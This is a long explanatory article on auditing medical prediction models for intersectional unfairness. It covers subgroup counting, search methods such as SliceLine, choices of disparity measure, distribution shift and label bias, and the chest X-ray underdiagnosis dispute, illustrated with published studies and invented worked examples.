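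Whether the model does worse for Black women than race and sex separately would predict depends partly on the scale. The model misses white women 1.5 times as often as white men, and Black men 1.8 times as often. Multiplying those ratios predicts a miss rate of 27% for Black women, so a result of 25% would be more than additive but less than multiplicative. The additive scale is usually more useful to a hospital because differences in miss rates translate directly into numbers of missed patients.

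The group whose rate most exceeds the additive prediction isn't necessarily the worst off. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* used census records of 10.7 million people to compare exclusion from social security. Among indigenous women with a disability, 19.8% were excluded, 1.6 points more than the 18.2% predicted by adding the separate penalties. Indigenous men with a disability were excluded more often, at 22.1%, although their rate was only 0.6 points above the prediction.

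The excess is also hard to measure because it depends on four estimates. With 100 positives in each cell of the invented example, the 95% interval is about −3 to 27 points for the excess and 14 to 36 points for the joint disparity. An auditor could be confident that the model misses far more Black women than white men without knowing whether that gap exceeds the sum of the separate race and sex gaps. The joint disparity alone would be reason enough to act.

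### Fair by race, fair by sex, unfair in every cell

Single-attribute audits can miss even an extreme failure. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that selects exactly the Black men and the white women. With 100 positives in each cell, the counts of flagged patients would be:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
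|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Sensitivity is 50% for each race and each sex, so separate audits by race and by sex find no difference. Yet the model misses every Black woman and every white man who has the condition. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. The example is artificial, but they found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

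If every cell has the same sensitivity, every marginal group has it too, because a marginal group's sensitivity is the average of its cells' sensitivities, weighted by the number of positives in each. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) shows that the same implication, from cells to marginal groups, holds more generally under weak conditions. Checking the cells is therefore the stricter test in principle, but in a finite sample many cells are empty or nearly empty.

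### Counting the groups

Suppose an audit uses five ethnicities, two genders and three insurance types. Each cell fixes one value of every attribute, so there are 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 cells. If the auditor may also leave attributes open, each attribute gains the option "any", which gives 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations. One of these has "any" for every attribute and so includes all patients. Excluding it leaves 71 groups.

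Adding four age bands gives 120 cells and 72 × 5 − 1 = 359 groups. Most of the new groups are narrow:

| Attributes fixed | Groups without age | Groups with four age bands |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 14 |
| Two | 31 | 71 |
| Three | 30 | 154 |
| Four | – | 120 |
| Total | 71 | 359 |

The number of patients does not grow with the number of groups. An auditor who stops at two attributes has 85 groups to check instead of 359, and those 85 are the larger ones.

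Adding attributes soon produces an unmanageable number of groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 cells in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* for a plausible European audit with nine ethnic backgrounds, twelve nationalities and four other attributes, before adding age. Including groups that leave some attributes unspecified would raise the total to 14,039. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) report 56 million possible groups for a US census dataset with 12 protected attributes and 138,554 people, or about 400 groups per person.

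### The lattice of groups

These groups form a lattice, a diagram with all patients at the top, where each level below specifies one more attribute. For example, the group of Asian women on Medicaid is directly below three parent groups: Asian women, Asian patients on Medicaid, and women on Medicaid. Every patient in this group also belongs to all three parents, so it cannot be larger than the smallest of them.

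With three attributes, each patient belongs to seven groups. If the model misses the death of a Black woman on Medicare, the miss lowers its sensitivity for Black patients, women, Medicare patients, Black women, Black patients on Medicare, women on Medicare, and Black women on Medicare. With four attributes, one miss lowers sensitivity for 15 groups. A ranking can therefore show many poor results that come from the same few patients. Cells avoid this repetition because they don't overlap, but they are the smallest groups in the lattice.

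### An intensive care audit with 30 cells

Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues published an audit of this kind, *Beyond Demographic Balance*, in October 2026, using the MIMIC-IV records. Their neural network predicts death among intensive care patients. They trained it on 17,883 stays, then retrained its final layers on a sample with equal numbers from every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The test set had 4,400 stays, 494 of which ended in death.

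The test set filled all 30 cells, but very unevenly. The largest cell had 817 patients and the smallest nine, with a median of 45.5. The median number of deaths per cell was five. Sensitivity for Black patients overall was 0.805, but the cells behind that figure varied widely. The published rates imply these counts:

| Black patients | Patients | Deaths | Deaths the model flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
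| All | 472 | 41 | 33 | 0.805 |
| Women on Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 0.944 |
| Women with "Other" insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 0.400 |
| Men on Medicare | 81 | 11 | 8 | 0.727 |
| Remaining three cells combined | 172 | 7 | 6 | 0.857 |

The gap between 0.944 and 0.400 is large but uncertain, since one more flagged patient would have raised 0.400 to 0.600. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval suited to small samples, runs from 0.12 to 0.77 for the women with "Other" insurance and from 0.74 to 0.99 for the women on Medicare. If both cells had the same true sensitivity, chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. But this pair stands out because its gap is large, and with 435 possible pairs among 30 cells, chance is more likely to produce such a split in at least one of them.

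Al Noman and colleagues call the lower estimate imprecise and use the contrast to illustrate what a marginal result can hide. The contrast shows that a marginal result can hide such a difference, but not that the model fails Black women with "Other" insurance. The cell appeared in their main comparison because it met both of their minimums, 100 patients and five deaths, but only the five deaths count towards sensitivity.

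The audit has stronger evidence on false alarms, since far more patients survived than died. Among white women who survived, the model wrongly flagged 15.3% of the 502 with "Other" insurance and 22.4% of the 594 on Medicare. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that difference. Age may explain it better, because Medicare patients are mostly older and the audit did not divide patients by age.

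### Choosing which groups to check

An auditor can write a list of groups in advance, score every possible group, or let a program search for the worst ones.

A prespecified list keeps the number of comparisons small and includes each group for a reason, but it misses failures that nobody suspected. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) suggests including only groups that represent plausible causes of inequality in the given setting. By this standard, if race and gender both qualify, so does every combination of the two. The rule therefore removes irrelevant attributes but does little to limit the number of groups formed from the rest.

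Exhaustive enumeration avoids that weakness, and a computer can easily score 359 groups. But it produces more chance findings, so the auditor has to correct for multiple testing. With dozens of attributes, computation also becomes a problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking all such combinations for unfairness is computationally hard in the worst case.

Search programs try to find the worst groups without scoring all of them. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes an early one, Slice Finder, which either trains a decision tree to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions or works down the lattice level by level. The lattice version doesn't search the subgroups of any group it finds to have a large and statistically significant gap. *AutoSlicer* (2022) has a similar rule and also skips the subgroups of any group that is too small.

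Slice Finder does not search within a group it has already reported. This keeps the results short and avoids listing nested groups repeatedly, but it can miss the subgroup with the worst errors. If it reported Black patients as a group, it would never examine Black women within that group, even if the model's errors were concentrated among them. Error rates can rise or fall as groups are divided further, so the result for a group does not show how the model performs on its subgroups.

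### How SliceLine searches

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, found a way to skip most groups and still guarantee finding the worst ones. The guarantee applies to groups above a minimum size, and "worst" means the highest value of this score:

score = α(r − 1) − (1 − α)(N/n − 1).

Here r is the group's error rate divided by the overall error rate, N is the number of patients in the dataset, and n is the number in the group. The first term raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for small size. The auditor sets the balance between them by choosing α between 0 and 1. α must be above 0.5, because otherwise no group can score above zero.

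Suppose a model is wrong about 880 of 4,400 patients (20%) and the auditor sets α to 0.95. The search then goes as follows.

1. SliceLine scores the marginal groups and drops any below the minimum size (the minimum support). By default this is 32 patients or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so here it is 44.
2. It combines the remaining groups into pairs. Before looking at any records, it works out how large each combination could be. If one parent has only 40 patients, the combination can't have more, so SliceLine drops it together with every narrower group below it.
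3. It limits the number of errors in the same way. Suppose there are 90 Asian patients on Medicaid, with 25 errors, and that the other two parents of the group "Asian women on Medicaid" are larger and have more errors. The group can then have at most 90 patients and 25 errors. Its best possible score is −2.0, so SliceLine drops it without examining it.
4. It scores the combinations that remain, updates its list of the worst groups and moves down a level. From then on it also drops any group whose best possible score is too low to enter the list.

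The search is exact, but small groups need a much higher error rate to score above zero. In this example, the threshold is about 30% for a group of 440 patients and about 70% for a group of 90. Raising α to 0.99 lowers the threshold for the group of 90 to about 30%. An auditor who accepts a setting without calculating these thresholds may unknowingly exclude nearly all small groups.

DivExplorer scores every group above the minimum size by its divergence, the group's rate minus the overall rate, with no size penalty. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, applied the method to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The false positive rate was 9% overall and 68% among men under 25 with more than three prior offences. The next group on the list was the same one without the restriction to men, and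 the method's lists often contain such overlapping groups. DivExplorer can also divide a group's divergence among its attributes. Here age and prior offences accounted for most of it and sex for little.

Minimum support counts patients rather than positive cases, which is a weakness in medical audits. In the intensive care audit, a minimum of 44 patients would admit about half the cells, and a typical cell of that size has about five deaths. An auditor measuring sensitivity should set the minimum on deaths instead.

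Approximate searches can also miss the worst group, so finding no serious disparity does not rule one out. Němeček and colleagues compared the search program of Kearns and colleagues with an optimisation method on five census datasets. When both looked for the same kind of group, the optimisation method consistently found groups with greater unfairness.

### Searching without recorded attributes

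All these methods need recorded attributes, but *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, from October 2026, tests a search that works without them. The researchers trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They then clustered images by that model's predictions and by visual features from a general-purpose image model. They formed 15 groups on 22,263 images and measured performance on a separate set of 22,281.

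Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered groups, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age and X-ray view. After a strict correction for multiple testing, seven of the 15 discovered groups differed significantly in sensitivity from all other images.

The comparison favours the discovered groups, however, because the clustering used the model's own predictions. A cluster of images that the model scores as likely positives will have high sensitivity and many false alarms. In the most extreme group, for example, the model flagged 98% of the enlarged hearts but also 98% of the normal ones. Some of the wide range therefore comes from how the researchers formed the groups.

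The researchers compared each group with the recorded attributes to find out what its members had in common. The X-ray view and beam direction mattered most, and sex had only a mild influence. The group of men with a high body mass index, in which the model missed nine in ten cases, was a cluster where such men were over-represented, not a group that a hospital could select from its records. Another group had a sensitivity of only 0.22 but no strong link to any attribute. When the researchers replaced the general image model with a biomedical one, the performance gaps were similar but the groups had different characteristics.

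In the most convincing check, the researchers planted failures by adding bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to some images so that each mark became a misleading sign of disease. The search separated all four combinations of the two marks, although it had no information about either. An audit that used only one mark missed the much larger gaps that appeared when both were considered, just as an audit by race alone can miss a failure among Black women.

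### Which groups deserve attention

No audit can protect every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that critics could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They therefore audit only groups that simple rules on protected attributes can describe, and multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. A model passes if no weighted disparity exceeds a chosen limit.

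Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. A group one tenth the size of another may have ten times the disparity and still pass. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data passes however badly the model performs for it. They argue for "minimal justice", the principle that the standard should not be lower for groups that already face disadvantage. Such groups are often small in the data.

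The weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is correct for 15% of patients in a group and 85% of patients overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted disparity is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is below the limit. If the hospital then collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted disparity becomes 0.14 and the model fails, though it has not become any worse.

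Weighting disparities by group size has some justification, because estimates for small groups are unreliable and the weighted disparity roughly reflects how many patients a failure affects, which helps decide what to repair first. But these reasons concern measurement and priorities, and neither justifies giving a small group a less accurate model.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, compare the model's results for every pair of intersectional groups as a ratio, without weighting by group size. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) argues that requiring fairness for every combination reduces statistical power, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Němeček and colleagues add that with many attributes, the measured ratio depends mostly on the assumption used to smooth small samples.

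Himmelreich and colleagues propose testing every group against the same fixed minimum while accounting for uncertainty. Until the data show otherwise, their "optimist" presumes that the model meets the minimum and their "pessimist" presumes that it does not. In the intensive care audit, the model's sensitivity for Black women with "Other" insurance could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.76 by the proposed formula, which is rough with five deaths. That range includes 0.70, so if 0.70 were the minimum, the data could not overturn either presumption.

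The optimist's test therefore brings back part of the original problem, since a small group can pass because there is too little evidence to fail it. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that this test might discourage data collection, although the score tended to improve with more data in their experiments on standard datasets. The pessimist's test rewards collecting data but would reject many good models because of a few small groups.

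*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) offers a third verdict. It calculates the smallest disparity that could be detected in each group and defines a "no-power zone" for groups with too few people to detect unfairness. This seems the most honest option for a medical audit because it separates the standard a group is owed from what the data can show. In the intensive care audit, 13 of the 30 cells had fewer than five deaths. An auditor could list these cells as untested, with their counts, and apply the same minimum to them once there are enough data.

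## Defining the disparity score

A disparity score compares a group's result on some measure, such as the share of ill patients the model misses, with a reference value, such as the average over all patients. The auditor chooses both the measure and the reference value, and either choice can change which group ranks worst.

### Five comparisons

Let m be a group's miss rate, which is 1 minus its sensitivity. The common scores are:

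| Compared with | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen reference group | m − m(ref) | m / m(ref) |
| The average over all patients | m − m(all) | m / m(all) |
| All patients outside the group | m − m(rest) | m / m(rest) |
| The best group | m − m(best) | m / m(best) |
| A fixed standard s | m − s | m / s |

Published audits use different comparisons to measure disparity. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses the largest group of each attribute as the reference. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares each group's AUROC with the overall value. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the lowest group value from the highest. FairLens uses perfect prediction as a fixed standard.

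The following invented example divides 1,000 patients with a condition into four groups. Group A is the largest and serves as the reference, group B has the lowest miss rate, and the hospital allows the model to miss up to 15% of patients. The differences are in percentage points.

| Group | Missed | Miss rate | From A | From all (20%) | From the rest | From B | From 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
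| A | 144 of 600 | 24% | 0 | +4 | +10.0 | +14 | +9 |
| B | 25 of 250 | 10% | −14 | −10 | −13.3 | 0 | −5 |
| C | 16 of 100 | 16% | −8 | −4 | −4.4 | +6 | +1 |
| D | 15 of 50 | 30% | +6 | +10 | +10.5 | +20 | +15 |

The same results as ratios:

| Group | To A | To all | To the rest | To B | To 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
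| C | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| D | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Four of the comparisons use the same number for every group, so the order from worst to best is always D, A, C, B. Comparing a group with the rest can change the order, because each group then has its own comparison. Group A makes up 60% of the patients and pulls the overall average towards its own result. Taking A out of the average reveals a larger gap:

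gap from the rest = gap from all × N/(N − n),

where N is the number of patients with the condition and n is the number of them in the group. The factor is 2.5 for A and only 1.05 for D. By difference, D is still slightly worse than A. By ratio, A is worse, because the patients outside A have a miss rate of only 14%. If the auditor divides sensitivities instead of miss rates, the ratios are 0.88 for A and 0.87 for D, and D is the worst group again.

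Ratios also exaggerate gaps between small rates. If a miss rate rises from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3, but the model misses only two more patients in every 100. A rise from 20% to 30% gives a ratio of only 1.5, even though the model misses ten more patients in every 100.

Some scores use the absolute difference, which can put a well-served group at the top of the ranking. In the example, B and D are both 10 points from the average, although B has the best result and D the worst. If the score is the absolute difference from A, D ranks below both B and C. An auditor looking for failures should use the signed difference.

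A reference group suits a specific question, such as whether the model misses more Black patients than white patients. But if the model serves the reference group badly, other groups look better than they should. For example, D's miss rate is twice the hospital's standard but only 6 points above A's. The best group's result shows what the model can achieve for some patients, though it may be partly luck. Lotfinia and colleagues subtract the lowest group result from the highest. This gives one number per attribute but doesn't identify the groups involved, so they report those separately.

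The advantage of a fixed standard is that one group's score doesn't depend on another's. With the other comparisons, a developer could shrink a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves well. Every group can also fail a fixed standard. The disadvantage is that someone has to justify the number chosen as the standard.

### Letting the clinical decision choose the measure

The measure should reflect what happens to a patient when the model is wrong. If a nurse acts only when an alert appears, a missed patient gets no help, so the auditor should rank groups by missed cases and also report false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, makes this an explicit step by examining three deployed clinical decision contexts and deriving the measure that matters in each.

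When a model looks for many diseases, an average over all of them can hide failures on rare ones. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) therefore reports the miss rate for rare chest X-ray findings separately, including the rate in the patient group where it is highest.

When doctors read the model's output as a numerical risk, calibration matters more than missed cases. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a group's calibration error as its average prediction minus the observed rate, and the calibration gap as one group's error minus another's. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 20% in each of two groups, but 20% of the first group and 30% of the second fall ill. The errors are 0 and −10 percentage points, so the gap is 10 points.

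One case is APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to judge whether their death rates are higher than expected. In a low-risk set containing half of the scored stays, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate, so a unit with many such patients could look better than it is. This use involves no alert threshold, so sensitivity would be the wrong measure.

AUROC is popular because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it can rank groups differently from sensitivity. In this invented example, the model raises an alert at a score of 0.50 or more:

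| Group | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Younger | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00 | 25% |

Every ill younger patient scores higher than every healthy younger patient, so the AUROC for this group is perfect. But the model misses three of the four ill younger patients because they score below 0.50. The model therefore does worse for older patients on AUROC but worse for younger patients on sensitivity.

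The review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes software built for adults that had AUROCs of 0.973 to 0.996 for several findings on children's chest X-rays. But at the adult threshold, it detected only half of the collapsed lungs in the youngest children, up to about two years old. Lowering the threshold raised this only to 60%. The AUROCs covered children of all ages, so they may also have hidden a weaker ability to tell ill infants from healthy ones.

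### When disease differs between groups

A high disparity score shows that results differ between groups, but the model may not be the cause. Even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when groups differ in health (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

Suppose patients have either severe or mild signs of a disease. In every group, 40% of those with severe signs and 10% of those with mild signs have it. A model predicts exactly these risks and raises an alert above 20%. No model with the same information could predict better. Two groups of 200 patients differ only in how many have severe signs:

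| | Group with more severe signs | Group with fewer severe signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with severe signs | 100 | 20 |
| Patients with the disease | 50 | 26 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 7% |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 40% | 40% |

The model gives the same output for any two patients with the same signs and is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its sensitivity differs by 49 points between them. Which group is worse off also depends on the measure. The group with fewer severe signs has more missed cases, while the other has more false alarms, and an alert is equally likely to be right in both.

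Pfohl and colleagues separate four simple ways groups can differ. The last column applies to models that do not receive group membership as an input.

| What differs between groups | Example | What explains the performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics (covariate shift) | More patients with severe signs | The mix of characteristics, if the model sees them |
| How common the disease is (label shift) | More cases that look the same on an X-ray | The share of patients with the disease |
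| Risk among patients with the same characteristics (outcome shift) | An unrecorded exposure in one group | Neither of these alone |
| How the disease appears (presentation shift) | Different symptoms in women | Neither of these alone |

If groups differ only in how common the disease is, sensitivity and the false positive rate should be the same in every group, because sensitivity is calculated only among patients with the disease and the false positive rate only among those without it. Accuracy can still differ. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, accuracy is 87% in a group where 10% of patients have the disease and 75% in a group where 50% do.

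To check whether patient mix explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues give all patients weights so that the full population has the same mix as the group. Then they calculate

adjusted gap = the group's result − the weighted result for all patients.

In the example, sensitivity is 63% across all 400 patients and 31% in the group with fewer severe signs. If the auditor weights the 400 patients so that 10% have severe signs, the weighted sensitivity is also 31%, and the adjusted gap is zero.

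A poor model can also have an adjusted gap of zero. If the model flagged only patients with mild signs, it would still treat similar patients in both groups alike, and the adjusted gap would again be zero. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method may fail to distinguish a poor model from a good one with unequal results, and they recommend using it together with an ordinary subgroup audit. The ordinary result also matters to patients because the model still misses 18 of the 26 ill people in the group. The hospital may need a lower threshold or a better test.

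Patient mix differed between insurance groups in a study by Lotfinia and colleagues. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of chest X-rays in the Medicare group but only 28% in the Medicaid group. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, false positive rates differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of 117 models. When they compared patients within the same hospital and age band, only 18 models still showed a significant difference. Some of this change was due to smaller groups, which raised the gap expected from chance alone from 0.020 to 0.054, but the median gap also fell, from 0.089 to 0.063.

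### When the recorded answer is wrong

An audit treats a recorded outcome as the truth, and a poor choice of outcome can hide a failure completely. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. Tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The score predicted future healthcare costs, and health systems used it as a measure of medical need.

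The researchers had scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Its programme automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors for consideration. The researchers chose calibration as their measure because the programme used scores to select patients, so patients with equal scores should have equal needs, whatever their race.

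At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the choice of outcome. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As Modenesi and colleagues point out, the score was approximately calibrated for costs in both groups. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong. The disparity appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues used illness as the outcome.

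An auditor can therefore repeat the ranking with a second outcome that depends less on access to care. This does not always need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for choosing among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as outcomes. The test uses 1,024 patients from the same case, about 3% of the available data.

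Modenesi and colleagues extended the analysis using a public synthetic version of the data, after converting the cost-based score into a prediction of illness. Their method sorts patients into "pockets" that are similar in the characteristics that predict the outcome. It forms the pockets using one set of patients and measures the model's errors on another. This separates two possible explanations for a racial gap. Black patients may be concentrated in a pocket where the model is wrong about everyone, or the model may be more wrong about Black patients than about similar white patients.

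Both were true here. The overall calibration error was undetectable, but the model predicted too little illness for the sickest third of patient-years and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a racial gap remained within it. Correcting the underprediction requires better predictions for very ill patients of any race, but that alone would not remove the racial gap. The method needs at least 100 observations from each group within a pocket, so it could not have tested the 23 visits at the top of the FairLens ranking.

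### When the dataset misrepresents patients

A gap can also come from how patients entered the dataset. Pfohl and colleagues show that if entry depends only on a patient's group or on the model's inputs, a model that is the best possible for each group in the dataset is also the best possible for each group in the full population. This is no longer guaranteed if entry depends on the disease together with the group, for example when ill people from one community rarely reach the hospital. An auditor cannot detect this from the dataset alone, because it has no records of the missing patients.

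Combining hospitals can create a similar problem. In the X-ray data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, all 552 Hispanic test patients came from a Boston hospital and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing these two groups partly means comparing two hospitals. With all patients combined, the median difference in false positive rate between the race groups with the highest and lowest rates was 21 percentage points. It was 12 points within the Boston hospital and 6 within Stanford.

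The evidence on AUROC is less clear. AUROC differed significantly between race groups in 40 of 117 models in the combined data, but in none within either hospital. However, the median difference in Boston was 0.060, almost the same as the 0.059 in the combined data, so the loss of significance there may be due more to the smaller number of patients than to removing the differences between hospitals.

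### The chest X-ray dispute

All three problems arose in a dispute over chest X-ray models. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public datasets: 371,858 images from Boston, 223,648 from Stanford and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained a model on all three combined.

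The paper focused on triage, where a patient labelled healthy may wait longer for a doctor. Each network predicted "no finding", meaning that the X-ray showed none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of X-rays with a recorded disease that the model labelled "no finding". The paper calls this a false positive rate because the predicted label is "no finding", but each false positive is a missed illness. The study used the same threshold for all patients.

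In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. Combined groups often had even higher rates. The model underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates. The researchers excluded groups with 15 or fewer members, as well as Medicare, because it overlaps heavily with age.

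The same groups generally had fewer false positives, meaning healthy patients whom the model called ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this pattern suggested selective underdiagnosis, because random noise would raise both false positives and missed diagnoses.

In the NIH data, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The researchers suggested that small numbers were part of the reason, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images of patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. The Boston data included race and insurance only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care, so the comparisons by race and insurance left out about 100,000 X-rays.

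The published confidence intervals come from training each model five times and testing it on the same patients each time. They show how much the result changes with retraining, but not how much it would change with different patients.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that this design could not show whether the models were biased. They raised three possible causes.

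Differences in age and disease frequency could produce this pattern when all groups share one threshold. In the Stanford data, 7% of X-rays of white women over 40 had the "no finding" label, compared with 9% for Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, the label appeared on 15% of X-rays for white women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. A model that gives a healthier group higher "no finding" scores will correctly clear more of its healthy patients but also wrongly clear more of its ill ones. Developers can correct this by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data.

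Wrong labels are harder to correct. Suppose 100 women in a group are ill, but doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A model that reproduces the doctors' labels will match the records perfectly but miss 20 ill women, while a model that detects all 100 will seem to raise 20 false alarms. The researchers had split each dataset at random, so the test data would contain the same kinds of errors as the training data. Bernhardt and colleagues saw a contradiction in assuming that biased labels had distorted the models' predictions and then using labels from the same source to measure the harm.

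Wrong labels are a serious problem for the measurement, but they do not easily explain the published result. In the example, they make a good model seem to overdiagnose the affected group, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in most of the groups with high underdiagnosis. The shared threshold explains that pattern more easily.

The third concern was random error in the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. For "no finding" in the Stanford data, the software scored only 0.76 against radiologists on F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Bernhardt and colleagues worried especially about label errors in small combined groups. In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised the broader problem that the groups differed in other ways.

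According to Lee's (2022) summary in *Diagnosis*, the original researchers replied that they agreed with several points, including those about disease frequency, biased training data and automatic labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use. In their original paper, they had also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease frequency differs, because missed patients suffer the same delay whatever the cause.

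The 2021 study showed that, judged by the recorded labels, using one threshold for everyone made disease much more likely to be missed in some groups than in others. Bernhardt and colleagues showed that this result could not identify the cause of the difference, but they ran no experiment to find it and did not claim that the models were fair. The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. A hospital can change a threshold in an afternoon, while correcting biased labels requires experts to reread the X-rays.

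### Imaging models since 2025

Lotfinia and colleagues tested the threshold explanation most directly. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine image encoders (networks that turn an image into numbers). Each model had a single threshold, set to detect 80% of cases in a validation sample.

Within each hospital, race groups differed significantly in false positive rate but not in AUROC (107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford). Groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients. They detected 50% of cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients.

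This pattern is expected when one group has lower scores overall and the same threshold applies to everyone. It supports Bernhardt and colleagues' account of the likely mechanism, but it does not contradict the finding of selective underdiagnosis, because a badly placed threshold selectively misses patients. The Hispanic group was again among those missed more often.

The result is limited because the differences in sensitivity between race groups were not statistically significant within either hospital. A non-significant AUROC difference also does not prove equality, since a typical model in Boston needed a difference of about 0.08 to reach significance. The study used the datasets' existing labels, so it cannot be used to rebut the objection that those labels are biased.

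*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) looked for label problems by checking how often radiologists disagreed about X-rays from each patient group. No group had disproportionate disagreement, and the paper concludes that label noise is probably not a major source of bias. This is evidence against random error but not against a shared bias, because radiologists who all tend to miss the same disease in the same group will agree with one another.

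A threshold probably doesn't fully explain the differences between age groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUROC differences between age groups within hospitals in 64 of 117 models. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), patients aged 40 to 64 had the highest AUROC in all three datasets tested. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer type of model, trained on images and text, and reports an underdiagnosis gap of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each of these groups had more than 25,000 members, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

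Changing the model can also change the gap. Askari and Golnari removed most of the information about sex, race and age that a simple linear classifier could extract from the encoded images, and underdiagnosis gaps between age groups shrank. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained models first on 565,154 synthetic X-rays with demographic groups in more equal numbers, then on real ones. Across more than 137,000 real test images from five institutions, this reduced the underdiagnosis gap by 19.3% and improved overall performance.

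Lotfinia and colleagues, by contrast, found that balancing race in the training data of their encoders left the gap in false positive rate almost unchanged. They added a simple classifier to a fixed encoder, whereas Moroianu and colleagues retrained whole disease classifiers. Training therefore seems to matter in some designs, but about four fifths of the underdiagnosis gap remained even in the more successful design.

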